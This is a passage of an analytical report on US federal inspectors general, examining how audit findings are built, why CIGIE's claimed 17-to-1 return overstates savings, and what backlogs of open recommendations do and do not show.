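# Do inspectors general improve agencies? Measuring compliance findings against performance

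## What inspectors general do and what it would mean to improve an agency

An inspector general (IG) heads an independent audit and investigation office, called an office of inspector general (OIG), inside a government agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 IGs established by statute in the United States federal government as of July 2026, in agencies as different as the Department of Defense and the Peace Corps. IGs look for fraud and waste and advise agencies on how to run their programs better.

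Supporters cite the financial return, with claims as high as 17 dollars back for every dollar spent. Critics, including the political scientist Paul Light, have complained for decades that IGs check whether an agency followed its rules but seldom whether its programs work. Both could be right, because an IG's office can recover a great deal of money from an agency that still does its job badly.

### The Inspector General Act of 1978

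Federal agencies had auditors long before they had inspectors general, but the auditors often worked for the people they audited. *The Inspector General Act of 1978* (1988), the House Committee on Government Operations' ten-year review of the law, describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, began to review internal audit in 18 departments and agencies in the late 1950s. In most of them, the internal auditor reported to an official who also ran activities the auditor was supposed to examine. In its own inquiries in the 1960s and 1970s, the committee found audit cycles as long as 20 years and some activities that nobody had ever audited. At the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, the central investigative unit had 10 investigators and a 10-year backlog of cases.

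The Department of Agriculture had tried to fix poor coordination among its audit and investigation units by putting them under a single inspector general. Several of the units had looked into the dealings of a businessman, Billie Sol Estes, over nearly ten years with almost no communication between them, and the department took no effective action until a newspaper ran the story. The Secretary then created the inspector general's office. In 1974 a later Secretary, Earl Butz, was able to abolish it because it existed only by a secretary's order.

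Congress wrote the position of inspector general (IG) into law for Health, Education and Welfare in 1976, for the new Department of Energy in 1977, and for 12 departments and agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978. Under the 1978 Act, IGs have two aims, to prevent and detect fraud, waste and abuse, and to promote economy, efficiency and effectiveness, which roughly means buying cheaply, getting a lot for the money and achieving what the program is for. An IG serves the first aim by catching a contractor who bills twice, and the second by working out why a job training program leaves people unemployed, which takes different skills.

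An IG can open audits, read the agency's records, issue subpoenas and hire staff without the agency head's permission. The agency head cannot stop an audit, except in some national security cases. But an IG cannot order changes. Johnson and Newcomer point out in *Searching for Fraud, Waste, Abuse, and Mismanagement* that agencies have no legal duty to accept a recommendation. They must, however, report its status to the IG.

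An IG cannot order an agency to act, but it has dual reporting, which means it reports both to the head of the audited organization and to a body above or outside its management, in this case Congress. The agency head can ignore the IG's findings but cannot keep them from Congress. Twice a year, the IG gives the agency head a report on the office's work, which the agency head must send to Congress within 30 days. The agency head may add comments but may not alter the report. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the IG can use a seven-day letter, which the agency head must forward within a week.

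Congress recognized in 1978 that inspectors general (IGs) would have difficulty answering to both their agency head and Congress, but judged that the advantages outweighed the difficulty. IGs still depend on their agency's cooperation to get information, and they can lose their jobs. Early in 2025, the President removed 18 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

### Audits, evaluations and investigations

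Offices of inspector general (OIGs) mainly conduct audits, inspections, and investigations. The Congressional Research Service gives an example of each from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), all concerning the time veterans wait for care: an audit of waiting times at several medical facilities in one regional network, an inspection of access and quality of care at a single facility, and an investigation of employees at one medical center who had allegedly manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals.

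An audit typically covers a whole program and follows GAO's standards, known as the Yellow Book. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025. An inspection or evaluation tends to be narrower, covering one facility or one aspect of a program, and follows the Blue Book. The Blue Book comes from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates federal IGs and publishes their combined results. The Yellow Book has more detailed requirements for evidence and documentation than the Blue Book. It also requires an audit organization to check the quality of its audits and sum up the results every year, which the Blue Book does not require of evaluators.

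An investigation concerns a person or a firm, and CIGIE has separate standards for it. It can end in prosecution, repayment, dismissal or debarment, which bars a contractor from federal business. The Department of Justice decides whether to prosecute. Investigations serve the Act's first aim almost by definition, while audits and evaluations could serve either aim.

The term "performance audit" covers nearly all the auditing that OIGs do apart from checks on financial statements, including audits that don't examine performance in the ordinary sense. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* sorts the possible objectives of a performance audit into program effectiveness and results, internal control (the procedures managers use to keep a program on course), compliance with laws and contracts, and analysis of future events. A performance audit can pursue several of these objectives or compliance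 alone, so the number of performance audits is a very poor measure of how often IGs examine whether programs work.

### How auditors build a finding

The unit that matters is the finding. In GAO's *Requirements*, the part of the online Yellow Book on evidence and findings, a finding has up to four elements:

- The criterion is the required or desired state of affairs.
- The condition is the state of affairs that the auditors found.
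- The cause is whatever accounts for the gap between the two.
- The effect is the consequence of that gap.

Auditors develop only the elements of a finding that their objective requires, so an audit meant to describe a program's current state can report only the condition. When auditors do establish a cause, they can base their recommendation on it.

Auditors start with a criterion, which largely determines what evidence they collect and what kind of finding they reach. GAO allows laws, regulations and contracts as criteria, as well as expected performance and benchmarks. If the criterion is a rule, auditors collect evidence about whether people obeyed it and reach a compliance finding, a finding that someone did not follow a rule, procedure or contract term. If the criterion is the program's purpose, they collect evidence about results and reach a performance finding, which concerns whether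 the program achieves its purpose and at what cost.

Compliance with rules is easier to audit than performance because the rules are already written down, and an agency can hardly object to its own regulations. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* explains that auditors assessing performance may use the program's stated goals or develop further criteria themselves, which they must be ready to defend. They may also find that the agency never collected the data they need. These difficulties are a reason to expect more findings about compliance than about performance.

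### One hospital, two audits

A hypothetical hospital audit illustrates a sound compliance finding. The hospital requires clerks to enter the date of every patient's first appointment request within one working day. Auditors sample 200 requests from the scheduling system and find that clerks entered 50 of them late. The criterion is the rule, and the condition is a 25 percent failure rate. The cause is that nobody trained the new clerks or checked their entries. The effect is that the hospital's waiting-time figures are unreliable. The auditors recommend training and a monthly check.

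Now suppose the auditors start from the hospital's stated goal, that patients see a specialist within 30 days of asking. They cannot trust the dates in the system, so they spend months working out the real waits from referral letters and telephone logs. They find a median wait of 60 days. The cause is that two of the five specialist posts are vacant and the consulting rooms are empty in the afternoons. The effect is that some patients arrive sicker and others give up. The recommendation is to fill the posts and open in the afternoons.

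Complying with the scheduling rule is different from seeing patients promptly. The hospital could adopt every recommendation from the audit and keep accurate records while patients still wait 60 days, or it could break the rule daily and see everyone within a week. The rule still matters because the hospital cannot manage its queue without accurate dates.

Suppose instead that the scheduling software silently drops any request that arrives while a clinic's calendar is full. Patients' requests are lost even though the clerks have followed every instruction. Reporting this would be a technical finding, which says that a system is unsafe or does not work, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The audit of the scheduling rule would miss the fault because its sample came from the system, which does not contain the lost requests. Auditors who started from the referral letters might notice patients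 with no appointment, but they would still need someone able to test the software to learn why.

Some findings concern both compliance and performance. If a regulation sets a 30-day limit on waits, a longer wait is a failure of both kinds. In 2018 the Department of Labor's IG concluded that Job Corps, a training program for young people, could not show that it placed participants in meaningful jobs related to their training. This is a performance finding, but the IG attributed the problem primarily to noncompliance with program policies and to weak help for participants in moving to work. How a researcher classifies such cases affects the total for each type.

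### From report to outcome

For a finding to improve an agency, the IG usually has to report it and recommend a change, the agency has to agree and implement the recommendation, and the program has to work differently for the people it serves as a result. The early steps are outputs, meaning things that the IG produces. In fiscal year 2017, OIGs issued 3,828 audit and evaluation reports, and their work led to 14,562 successful prosecutions, civil actions, debarments and personnel actions, according to CIGIE figures that Johnson and Newcomer cite. An outcome is a change in the agency or its programs. GAO makes the same distinction for the programs that auditors examine. For aviation safety inspections, the output might be the number of inspections completed, and the outcome might be the percentage drop in safety problems at later inspections.

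Any step in this chain can fail. The hospital may refuse to open in the afternoons. It may agree to fill the vacant posts, advertise them, report the recommendation as implemented, and attract no applicants. Or it may hire two specialists and find that the auditors had the cause wrong and the bottleneck was the laboratory. The outcome can also improve without every step, as when managers reject a recommendation, a newspaper reports the audit, and Congress funds more doctors. A recommendation's status, whether open (not yet recorded as implemented or otherwise closed) or closed, is therefore weak evidence of whether the agency improved.

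Official checks on the IGs themselves mostly measure outputs and compliance with professional standards. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has argued that the figures IGs must report twice a year focus on outputs such as the dollar value of disallowed costs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the group has also objected that when one IG office reviews another, it checks whether the office met professional standards but doesn't evaluate the quality or effectiveness of its work.

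### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the chain holds and the hospital's median wait falls from 60 days to 40 in the year after the audit. The audit may not have caused all of that drop. The hospital may already have been recruiting, or a private clinic may have opened nearby. Auditors also tend to go where things look worst, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one even if nobody intervenes. The audit's effect is the difference between the actual wait and the counterfactual, the wait that would have followed without the audit. Evaluators have to estimate the counterfactual because they can't observe it.

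One way to estimate the audit's effect is to compare the hospital with similar ones that had no audit. If their median wait fell from 58 days to 45 over the same year, 13 days of the audited hospital's 20-day drop probably had nothing to do with the audit, which leaves an estimated effect of 7 days. This estimate is good only if waits at the audited hospital would otherwise have fallen as much as they did at the others. That is hard to believe if a scandal both brought in the auditors and scared managers into acting. GAO warns auditors of a similar problem when they assess a program, because outside factors also affect its outcomes, and suggests using program evaluation methods to separate the program's effects from those of other factors.

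An IG's estimated effect also depends on the counterfactual. One can compare a hospital with and without a particular audit, or a hospital system with and without an IG. If there were no IG, GAO, a journalist or the hospital's own staff might have found the same problem, perhaps later. The institution might therefore add less than the sum of its audits, even if an individual audit does a lot of good. It might also add more, because of deterrence.

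The Act requires IGs to prevent fraud as well as detect it, but a manager who doesn't pad an invoice for fear of an audit doesn't appear in any statistics. A drop in findings can also mean either that deterrence worked or that detection got worse. The number of findings is roughly the number of existing weaknesses multiplied by the detection rate, which is the share of those weaknesses that auditors find. Suppose an office finds 40 of 100 weaknesses one year and 20 the next. It may have deterred half the problems, leaving 50 weaknesses and the same 40 percent detection rate, or all 100 may still be there and the auditors may have become half as good at finding them.

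Fear of audit ought to work best against deliberate acts such as fraud. It seems less likely to prevent a software fault that nobody knows about, except by prompting people to test more carefully before the auditors arrive. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, when relief programs lost heavily to fraud, officials have also wanted IGs to advise agencies on anti-fraud controls while they are still designing programs. The Congressional Research Service notes a drawback, which is that IGs may later have to audit controls they helped design.

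### Which evidence observes which link

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Accounting claims, including the 17-to-1 return, put dollar values on what IGs report, so they measure something close to output. Recommendation tracking covers the middle steps, agreement and recorded implementation. Interviews and surveys collect the views of IGs and the people around them on how IGs choose their work and what it achieves, which is relevant to choosing a criterion. Counts of findings in published reports show what auditors wrote about but not what they missed.

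Researchers can compare offices, or one office over time, to see whether differences in oversight go with differences in results, but the value of the comparison depends on how alike the agencies were to begin with. In experiments, researchers assign audits at random and measure what happens, which gives the best evidence on the last link in the chain and on what would have happened without an audit. Experiments can also measure deterrence if researchers announce the audits in advance. Case studies trace one chain from end to end. When an accident or a later test has exposed a technical weakness, they can also show whether auditors had found it, which is rare evidence on the detection rate.

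## The claimed return of 17 dollars for every dollar spent

The 17-to-1 return comes from CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal year 2025. CIGIE adds up three sums from the year's work at more than 70 OIGs:

- Funds to be put to better use, $22.9 billion. Auditors estimate that agencies could save or redirect this money by following their recommendations.
- Questioned costs, $22.1 billion. Auditors say that this spending broke a rule, lacked documents or was unnecessary.
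- Investigative receivables and recoveries, $20.6 billion. Courts and settlements required people and firms to pay this money, or they repaid it voluntarily.

The total is $65.6 billion. Dividing it by the OIGs' budgets of about $3.9 billion gives 16.8, which CIGIE rounds to 17.

CIGIE calls the total "potential savings", but its leaders have also presented it as money earned. Mark Greenblatt, who then chaired CIGIE, told Federal News Network that the 26-to-1 figure for fiscal 2023 was a "remarkable return on investment". But more than two-thirds of the $65.6 billion is money that auditors recommended agencies save or recover, and CIGIE counts all of it even if the agencies never do so.

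### Questioned costs

In a fiscal 2025 review, the Department of Agriculture's OIG checked how the department monitored the 15 organizations that received grants under its relief program for farm and food workers. The department could not show how it had ensured that they used the money for authorized purposes, so the OIG reported over $548 million in unsupported costs, which are questioned costs that lack adequate documentation.

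The questioned cost is $548 million whether the organizations misspent the money or passed all of it on to farm workers and kept poor records. If they find their receipts, the government will recover nothing because it didn't lose any money.

A questioned cost becomes money in the Treasury only if the agency's managers agree that the government should not have paid it, which makes it a disallowed cost. They then have to collect the money from a grantee or contractor that may have spent it, gone bankrupt or gone to court. CIGIE counts the cost before any of this happens. In the Agriculture case, the department had reached a formal decision on two of the four recommendations by the time CIGIE reported.

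Some audits do bring money back. CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal 2024 describes an audit of federal aid to struggling pension plans. The OIG of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation found that plans had included thousands of dead people in their applications, and the plans agreed to return more than $100 million. The OIG then used statistical models to identify risky applications among roughly 2,400 plans, and recoveries had passed $260 million by the following year's report.

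A questioned cost is usually the dollar value of a compliance finding. The Agriculture review found weak monitoring, which is worth fixing, but it doesn't show whether the grants relieved hardship among farm workers.

### Funds to be put to better use

This category is closer to performance, since auditors have to ask whether an agency could get the same result for less. CIGIE's examples are cutting spending, releasing money that an agency has committed but no longer needs, and avoiding unnecessary purchases. The figure is a forecast that includes an assumption about what would otherwise have happened.

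Suppose auditors advise ten hospitals to buy their scanners together and estimate that this would save $10 million over five years. The auditors have to guess the discount, the number of scanners and the price each hospital would otherwise have paid. If the hospitals were already planning a joint purchase, the audit saves nothing, but the OIG can still report $10 million in savings.

Putting money to better use also differs from saving it. An agency that cancels a $10 million contract may spend the money on something else, in which case taxpayers pay as much as before. They gain only if the new purchase is worth more than the old one, and auditors seldom estimate whether it is.

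### Receivables and recoveries

Investigations come closest to producing cash. CIGIE counts restitution, fines and special assessments from criminal cases; damages, penalties, settlements and forfeitures from civil cases; and anything the subject of an investigation repays voluntarily. However, it counts the sums courts order during the year, and people do not always pay them.

Two cases from the fiscal 2025 report show how much the difference between money ordered and money paid can matter. A Nevada man took millions in pandemic loans, gambled with the money in Las Vegas and bought luxury vehicles. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison and ordered him to pay over $11 million in restitution and forfeit two vehicles and three properties, but it is hard to see where the rest of the money would come from. By contrast, a telecom company and its owner, convicted of stealing from a Federal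 Communications Commission program, paid over $128 million in penalties and restitution. CIGIE's category counts the full amount in both kinds of case.

The total also includes fines and penalties, which are not savings in the defrauded program. The Department of Transportation's OIG investigated a helicopter firm for fraud involving aircraft parts, and the court fined the firm $4.9 million. That fine counts toward the total, although the purpose of the case was to stop people from flying in unsafe helicopters.

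OIGs rarely do this work alone. In the telecom case, the Commission's OIG worked with the Department of Justice, the Internal Revenue Service, the Postal Inspection Service and another inspector general. CIGIE attributes $8.2 billion of the year's $20.6 billion to joint investigations. When several OIGs report the same case, CIGIE tries to count it only once.

### Costs outside the OIGs' budgets

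The $3.9 billion covers only the OIGs' own spending. It excludes the cost of the prosecutors and courts that most investigations need to bring in any money. It also excludes the time agency staff spend answering auditors' questions and carrying out recommendations, which can be considerable if a recommendation calls for a new computer system or layer of checks. Nor does it include the classified budgets of the intelligence agencies' IGs.

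CIGIE's audit figures include some work by auditors outside the OIGs. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits military contractors, performs audits under agreements with OIGs, and CIGIE adds the results to its total. CIGIE warns that more than one OIG may report the same contract audit. Both practices raise the ratio because they add to the returns without adding the corresponding costs.

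An office's claimed return can be much higher than its actual return. A hypothetical office costs $1 million a year and questions $10 million in spending, so it claims a return of 10 to 1. Managers agree that $5 million was improper, collect $2 million of it, and spend $500,000 of staff time on the audit and the collection. The government has spent $1.5 million and received $2 million, a return of about 1.3 to 1. The office has still paid for itself, and the audit may have had other benefits.

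### The ratio under stricter rules

CIGIE's predecessor, the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, used a stricter counting rule. For fiscal 1996, it reported that managers had agreed to change their plans for $15.1 billion and to cancel or seek reimbursement of over $5.5 billion in questioned costs. It also reported $1.1 billion in recoveries from investigations. In *A Progress Report to the President* for fiscal 2001, the council claimed over $24.5 billion in potential savings, a figure that included managers' decisions on recommendations. Adding $3.7 billion in recoveries and dividing by budgets of about $1.4 billion gives a ratio of roughly 20 to 1. Because the counting rule has changed since then, the similarity to today's ratio does not show that IGs have performed steadily for 25 years.

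By fiscal 2018, CIGIE's headline savings figure included everything auditors recommended. Its annual report for that year claimed $34 billion in savings from audits, which equals the total questioned costs and funds to be put to better use in the year's recommendations. Managers had agreed to $12.4 billion of it. CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal 2023 lists the agreed amounts separately, going back to 2013.

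The table below uses these columns to recompute the ratio. It shows the return CIGIE claimed for each dollar of OIG budgets, followed by two stricter versions. The first counts only the audit savings that managers agreed to, plus the money from investigations. The second leaves out audits.

| Fiscal year | CIGIE's claim | Agreed audit amounts plus investigations | Investigations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
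| 2018 | 20 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| 2019 | 16 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| 2021 | 22 | 21.3 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 26 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | not published | 4.7 |
| 2025 | 17 | not published | 5.3 |

Counting only the amounts that managers agreed to lowers the returns and changes how the years rank. Fiscal 2023 has the highest claimed return in the table and the lowest return on agreed amounts. In fiscal 2021, managers agreed to almost as much as auditors recommended, so the return falls only slightly from the claimed 22 to 1.

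The amounts that managers agreed to are also flawed. Through fiscal 2019, CIGIE counted an agreement only if it came in the same year as the recommendation, which left out managers who took longer to decide. Since fiscal 2020, it has included agreements on amounts that auditors identified in earlier years. As a result, the agreed total for better uses of funds in fiscal 2020 was $21.5 billion, although auditors recommended $16.5 billion that year.

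Adding up several years reduces this problem. From fiscal 2013 to 2023, auditors recommended savings and questioned costs worth $571.9 billion, and managers agreed to $296.9 billion, or 52 percent. If managers agreed to the same share of the $45 billion in fiscal 2025, the return for that year would be about 11 to 1 instead of 17 to 1. This estimate is rough because the share varied enormously from year to year. The published totals don't allow a better one, since CIGIE left the agreed amounts out of its tables for fiscal 2024 and 2025.

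Investigations alone returned about 5 dollars for every dollar spent in fiscal 2025. This figure comes closest to money actually collected, but it overstates the money recovered by including court orders that people will never pay. It also understates the return on investigations by including the whole cost of the audit staff.

Congress cannot tell from any of these ratios what another dollar of IG funding would return. An IG with a limited budget will presumably take the most promising cases first, so the next case should return less than the average one. Even if the average return really is 17 to 1, the return on the last auditor hired could be 3 to 1.

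CIGIE's tables also contain arithmetical errors. In the fiscal 2025 report, the 2018 entry for funds to be put to better use has a decimal point in place of a comma, so $21.1 billion becomes $21.1 million. As a result, the printed ten-year total is $302.8 billion instead of $323.9 billion. The 2024 edition has the same mistake. The 2023 edition prints the entry correctly, but its total is still about $21.1 billion too low. Its agreed amounts for better use of funds add up to $220 billion, but the printed total is $88.8 billion. These errors don't affect the 17-to-1 claim, which uses a single year's figures, but anyone using the longer series should add up the rows.

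### The peak of 2023

OIGs recommended that agencies put $14.6 billion to better use in fiscal 2019. That amount rose to $55.6 billion in 2021 and $74.6 billion in 2023, then fell to $26.4 billion in 2024 and $22.9 billion in 2025. The return claimed in CIGIE's report also rose, from 16 to 1 in the 2019 edition to 22 to 1 in the 2021 edition and 26 to 1 in the 2023 edition, then fell.

IGs are unlikely to have become so much better at their jobs and then so much worse. They issued 2,685 audit, inspection and evaluation reports in fiscal 2019 and 2,217 in fiscal 2023, yet the claimed savings were more than twice as large in 2023. A few very large estimates could produce this pattern, but CIGIE's tables give one total for all offices and do not identify the reports behind the peak.

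Figures from single offices account for only a small part of the government-wide total. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General identified $6.3 billion in funds to be put to better use, about 8 percent of the year's total, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2023. The Department of Defense's office, now called the Department of War OIG, identified only $20.1 million in the same six months, according to its *Semiannual Report to the Congress*.

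The Labor figures suggest how a single estimate could create much of a peak. In the same six months, the office reported that a pandemic unemployment program had made nearly $35 billion in overpayments, at a minimum. The office identified only $6.3 billion in better uses and $278 million in questioned costs in that period, so it cannot have counted the whole sum under either heading. If an OIG did classify an estimate of this size as funds to be put to better use, it would account for nearly half of the 2023 peak.

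The Small Business Administration (SBA) had an even larger problem. The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Fall 2023 Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) includes an estimate that the agency paid out over $200 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic loans and grants, more than twice CIGIE's total for all OIGs that year. The SBA office claimed $4.2 billion in "total dollar accomplishments" for the six months. An estimate of losses to fraud can be very useful to Congress, but it doesn't show how to recover the money.

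Managers also agreed to much less of the 2023 peak than of the high figures from the two years before it. They agreed to put $54.7 billion to better use in fiscal 2021 and $43.5 billion in fiscal 2022, but only $4 billion in fiscal 2023, some of which auditors had identified in earlier years. Managers may have rejected the rest or may not have decided yet. The later editions omit agreed amounts, so they can't be used to tell which.

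Investigative receivables and recoveries have also had peaks, the largest in fiscal 2014, when they reached $32.7 billion. CIGIE attributes more than $27 billion of that to settlements with financial institutions over mortgage investments. The total fell to $10.3 billion the next year. Much of the 2014 total therefore reflects earlier misconduct that contributed to a financial crisis.

In June 2024, CIGIE published a guide to estimating and classifying monetary impact, in an effort to make the audit figures more consistent. More than 50 people from more than 20 OIGs worked on it. The audit total was lower in fiscal 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, but the guide may not have contributed to the decline.

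Even for a single year, the total depends on the source. In fiscal 2024, OIGs uploaded over 2,600 reports to CIGIE's public website, with about $23 billion in potential savings. CIGIE's tables attribute $52.7 billion to audit recommendations for the same year. The tables include contract audits, which may account for part of the difference.

### Differences between offices

A high claimed return does not necessarily mean that the auditors are skilled, because it also depends on how much the agency spends. For example, two OIGs might each cost $2 million a year and find half the waste at their agencies, where waste is 2 percent of spending. If one agency spends $10 billion a year, its OIG finds $100 million and claims a return of 50 to 1. If the other spends $100 million, its OIG finds $1 million, which is less than the office costs. If the auditors at the large agency found only half as much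 waste, they would still claim 25 to 1.

Real OIGs differ at least this much in how much money they could recover. The Department of Health and Human Services pays for Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest public health insurance programs, and Healthcare Dive reported that its OIG expected recoveries of more than $3.44 billion for fiscal 2023. The OIG for the Architect of the Capitol, the agency that looks after the Capitol building and its grounds, caught a supervisor stealing and selling copper, and he repaid $73,747.65. Investigating him may have taken just as much skill as investigating a hospital chain.

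The dollar amounts an inspector general reports depend on how an agency spends its money as well as how much it spends. In the six months to September 2023, the Defense office reported $1.7 billion in questioned costs, about six times as much as the Labor office. Labor reported over 300 times as much as Defense in funds to be put to better use, although Defense spends far more in an ordinary year. Defense buys much of what it needs from contractors, whose bills auditors can question line by line, while Labor had just overseen emergency benefits that states paid in a hurry to millions of people.

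An IG office's ratio depends on its auditors, but also on the size of the agency, the kind of spending they audit and how badly the agency's managers control that spending. An IG who persuaded an agency to prevent fraud would eventually have less of it to report. Researchers have used these ratios to measure the quality of an office, but that makes sense only if they can account for the other influences.

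### How GAO counts

GAO claims much higher returns than the IGs do. GAO (2023) put its benefits for fiscal 2023 at $70.4 billion, or 84 dollars for every dollar invested in it. Government Executive (2024) reported a return of 76 to 1 for the following year. Yet GAO's rule is stricter than CIGIE's, because GAO counts a financial benefit only after Congress or an agency has acted on its work.

Under GAO's rule, none of the Agriculture department's $548 million would count until the department recovered some of it or changed its spending. GAO (2026) credits its work with $62.7 billion in achieved benefits in fiscal 2025, close to CIGIE's total for the same year. It separately estimates what its open recommendations might save and cautions that the actual benefits depend on whether, how and when someone acts on them.

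The difference matters because agencies leave many recommendations undone. According to Government Executive, agencies had implemented 70 percent of GAO's recommendations after four years, compared with 75 percent a year earlier and a goal of 80 percent. If GAO counted recommendations as CIGIE does, it could also claim credit for the 30 percent that agencies had not implemented.

GAO's method still leaves the counterfactual open, since Congress may have wanted to cut a program for years and found a GAO report convenient.

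GAO's figures are volatile as well. In testimony to the U.S. Senate on its budget for fiscal 2020, GAO claimed savings of over $75 billion in the previous year, a return of 124 to 1. The next annual figure, from GAO (2019), was $214.7 billion, or 338 to 1, and $136.1 billion of it came from lower costs for weapons procurement. GAO waits for action before claiming a benefit, but one very large item can still dominate a year's total.

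GAO's higher ratios also don't show that it has better auditors than the OIGs, because GAO works for Congress, which can change the law for a whole industry. For example, GAO has an open recommendation that Medicare pay the same rates for certain visits in a doctor's office as in a hospital outpatient department, which GAO says could save $156.9 billion over ten years. An IG could recommend such a change, but IGs spend much of their time on how agencies run the programs Congress has already designed.

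### Work without a dollar figure

Defenders of IGs can reply that the total is also too low, because much of IGs' work can't be valued in dollars. CIGIE cautions that its figures "do not tell the entire story" and notes that many recommendations are qualitative. GAO likewise listed 1,220 benefits of its own work in fiscal 2023 that it could not measure in dollars.

CIGIE's highest award in 2023 went to a team at the Department of Veterans Affairs OIG. The team reviewed the medical records of 480 patients with suicidal behavior, along with the department's policies, staff training and a survey of over 3,000 clinicians, to find ways to prevent suicides among veterans. If the work saved lives, it was worth a great deal, but it would add little or nothing to the claimed return. Neither would an inquiry into harassment at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation add much, if anything, though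 all five senior officials under review left the agency afterward.

The total also leaves out deterrence, and it can leave out prevented fraud even when someone has estimated its size. In June 2025, the Health and Human Services OIG took part in a national operation against health care fraud that led to charges against 324 people. The alleged schemes aimed to take more than $14.6 billion, and CIGIE reports that the vast majority of the money never reached the perpetrators. Only amounts that courts order or defendants repay will count as receivables and recoveries.

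This reply is sound, but it does not support the 17-to-1 ratio. An unsupported grant payment is not a saving, however valuable it is to prevent suicides, and nobody knows whether the ratio's omissions are larger or smaller than its exaggerations. The omitted benefits also mostly concern safety, quality of care and whether programs work, which are the subjects of performance and technical findings. An OIG that spent its entire budget on reviews like the one of suicidal veterans would have a claimed return near zero, so an IG whom Congress judges by dollars has a reason to audit something else.

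## What unimplemented recommendations show

Most of the savings IGs claim depend on someone following their recommendations. In June 2026, CIGIE's public website listed 12,413 open recommendations, more than 2,000 of them over five years old. The total depends partly on how many recommendations IGs write, how long the changes take and who decides that they are complete, so it is an imperfect measure of how badly agencies respond to audits, though members of Congress often treat it as one.

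### From report to closure

After an audit, the agency must issue a formal decision on each finding, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees management across the executive branch, recommends that agencies resolve audits within six months. If managers agree with a recommendation, they propose a corrective action and a completion date. Their staff carry out the action and send the auditors evidence, and the recommendation can then be closed.

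The *Recommendations Tracker*, a public list kept by the IG's office at the Department of Health and Human Services, includes an example of this process. Auditors found that some of the department's technology contracts lacked required cybersecurity language. They recommended adding the language to existing contracts and checking new contracts for it before award. The department agreed to both. By late August 2026 it had dealt with the existing contracts, but the recommendation on new ones was still open, with the next update due in February 2027.

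A recommendation can also be closed without being implemented. The Administration for Children and Families, part of HHS, agreed to four recommendations about contracts in its program for unaccompanied migrant children, including one to verify that contracts contained measurable performance standards. All four were marked "Closed Unimplemented" in February 2026. Counts of open recommendations exclude such cases, though counts of unimplemented recommendations may include them.

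GAO's recommendations stay open until GAO designates them as implemented or not implemented, as its *Reports & Testimonies* explains. An IG's recommendations can have two records. The Social Security Administration's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* to Congress lists the IG's view of each recommendation in one column and the agency's view in another. An agency can close a recommendation in its own records while the IG still considers it undone. Even then, the Inspector General Act requires IGs to tell Congress about significant earlier recommendations on which corrective action is incomplete, as HHS-OIG notes.

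### The size of the backlog

The House oversight committee counted 10,894 open IG recommendations in 2009 and 16,906 in 2012, according to Federal News Network's *As sequestration cuts loom, unimplemented IG recommendations could save billions*. The committee put the potential savings from the 2012 recommendations at $67 billion, a figure that depends on the same kind of estimates as the claimed return on IGs' budgets. As automatic budget cuts approached, its members told agencies they had no excuse for further delay.

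There were 12,413 open recommendations in June 2026, about 27 percent fewer than in 2012. This comparison is rough because the committee and the website may have covered different offices or used different cutoff dates. The website's total has also been as high as 13,785.

The committee linked large backlogs to long vacancies in IG posts, arguing that an acting IG is less able to set long-term priorities. However, the vacancies were at large agencies such as Defense and Homeland Security, which would probably have many open recommendations even with a permanent IG.

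### New recommendations and time to close

Even a prompt agency has open recommendations, because auditors keep making new ones. GAO makes this point about its own list, to which it added more than 1,800 recommendations in fiscal 2025. If recommendations close as fast as new ones arrive, the number open at any time is:

open recommendations = new recommendations per year × average years open

The Project on Government Oversight reports in *Shining a Brighter Light on the Work of Our Federal Watchdogs* that 73 inspectors general made more than 7,000 recommendations in 2018. At 7,000 a year, a backlog of 12,413 means the average recommendation stays open for about 1.8 years. If every change needed 18 months, 10,500 recommendations would be open even with no unnecessary delay.

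IGs have probably made fewer recommendations in recent years. They issued 2,685 audit, inspection and evaluation reports in fiscal 2019, but National Law Review puts the fiscal 2025 number at close to 2,000. If the number of recommendations fell in proportion, it would now be about 5,200 a year, and the average time open would be 2.4 years. A recent fall also means the backlog may not be in a steady state, so neither average is precise.

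Averages also hide large differences in how long recommendations stay open. If every open recommendation had the same chance of closing each month, an average of 1.8 years would leave about 5,400 open for less than a year and only about 700 open for more than five years. CIGIE's website lists between 3,000 and 4,000 in the first group and at least 2,000 in the second. An average of 2.4 years would leave about 4,300 and 1,500, which is closer to the actual counts but still has too few in the second group. Some recommendations evidently close within months while others stay open for years. The Interior Department OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress for the Period Ending March 31, 2025* mentions 23 new recommendations that closed before the six-month period ended.

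A backlog can also shrink because auditors make fewer recommendations. The Partnership for Public Service found that OIGs in Cabinet departments issued 15 percent fewer audit reports on average in the first half of fiscal 2026 than in 2020–2024. Their average staff was 19 percent smaller than in December 2024. If all IGs made 15 percent fewer recommendations and agencies took as long as before to act on them, the backlog would eventually fall from 12,413 to about 10,550. Agencies would look more responsive only because auditors had found fewer problems or done less auditing.

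The number of unimplemented recommendations is easier to interpret alongside the number completed. HHS-OIG listed 1,189 unimplemented recommendations in December 2025 and 1,051 in September 2026. Over the same nine months, the number implemented since fiscal 2017 rose from 3,163 to 3,529. The department and its partners completed 366 recommendations, but the unimplemented list fell by only 138, so about 228 new ones must have been added, net of any removed for other reasons. The backlog shrank because they implemented many of the auditors' recommendations, but these counts don't measure how much difference that made.

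### The Social Security backlog

SSA OIG's *Office of the Inspector General Audit Recommendations that Had Not Been Implemented* (2026) counts 183 unimplemented recommendations as of January 29, 2026. SSA had closed 89 of them in its own records. It disagreed with 30 of these and generally took no action on them. It considered the other 59 implemented, but OIG did not.

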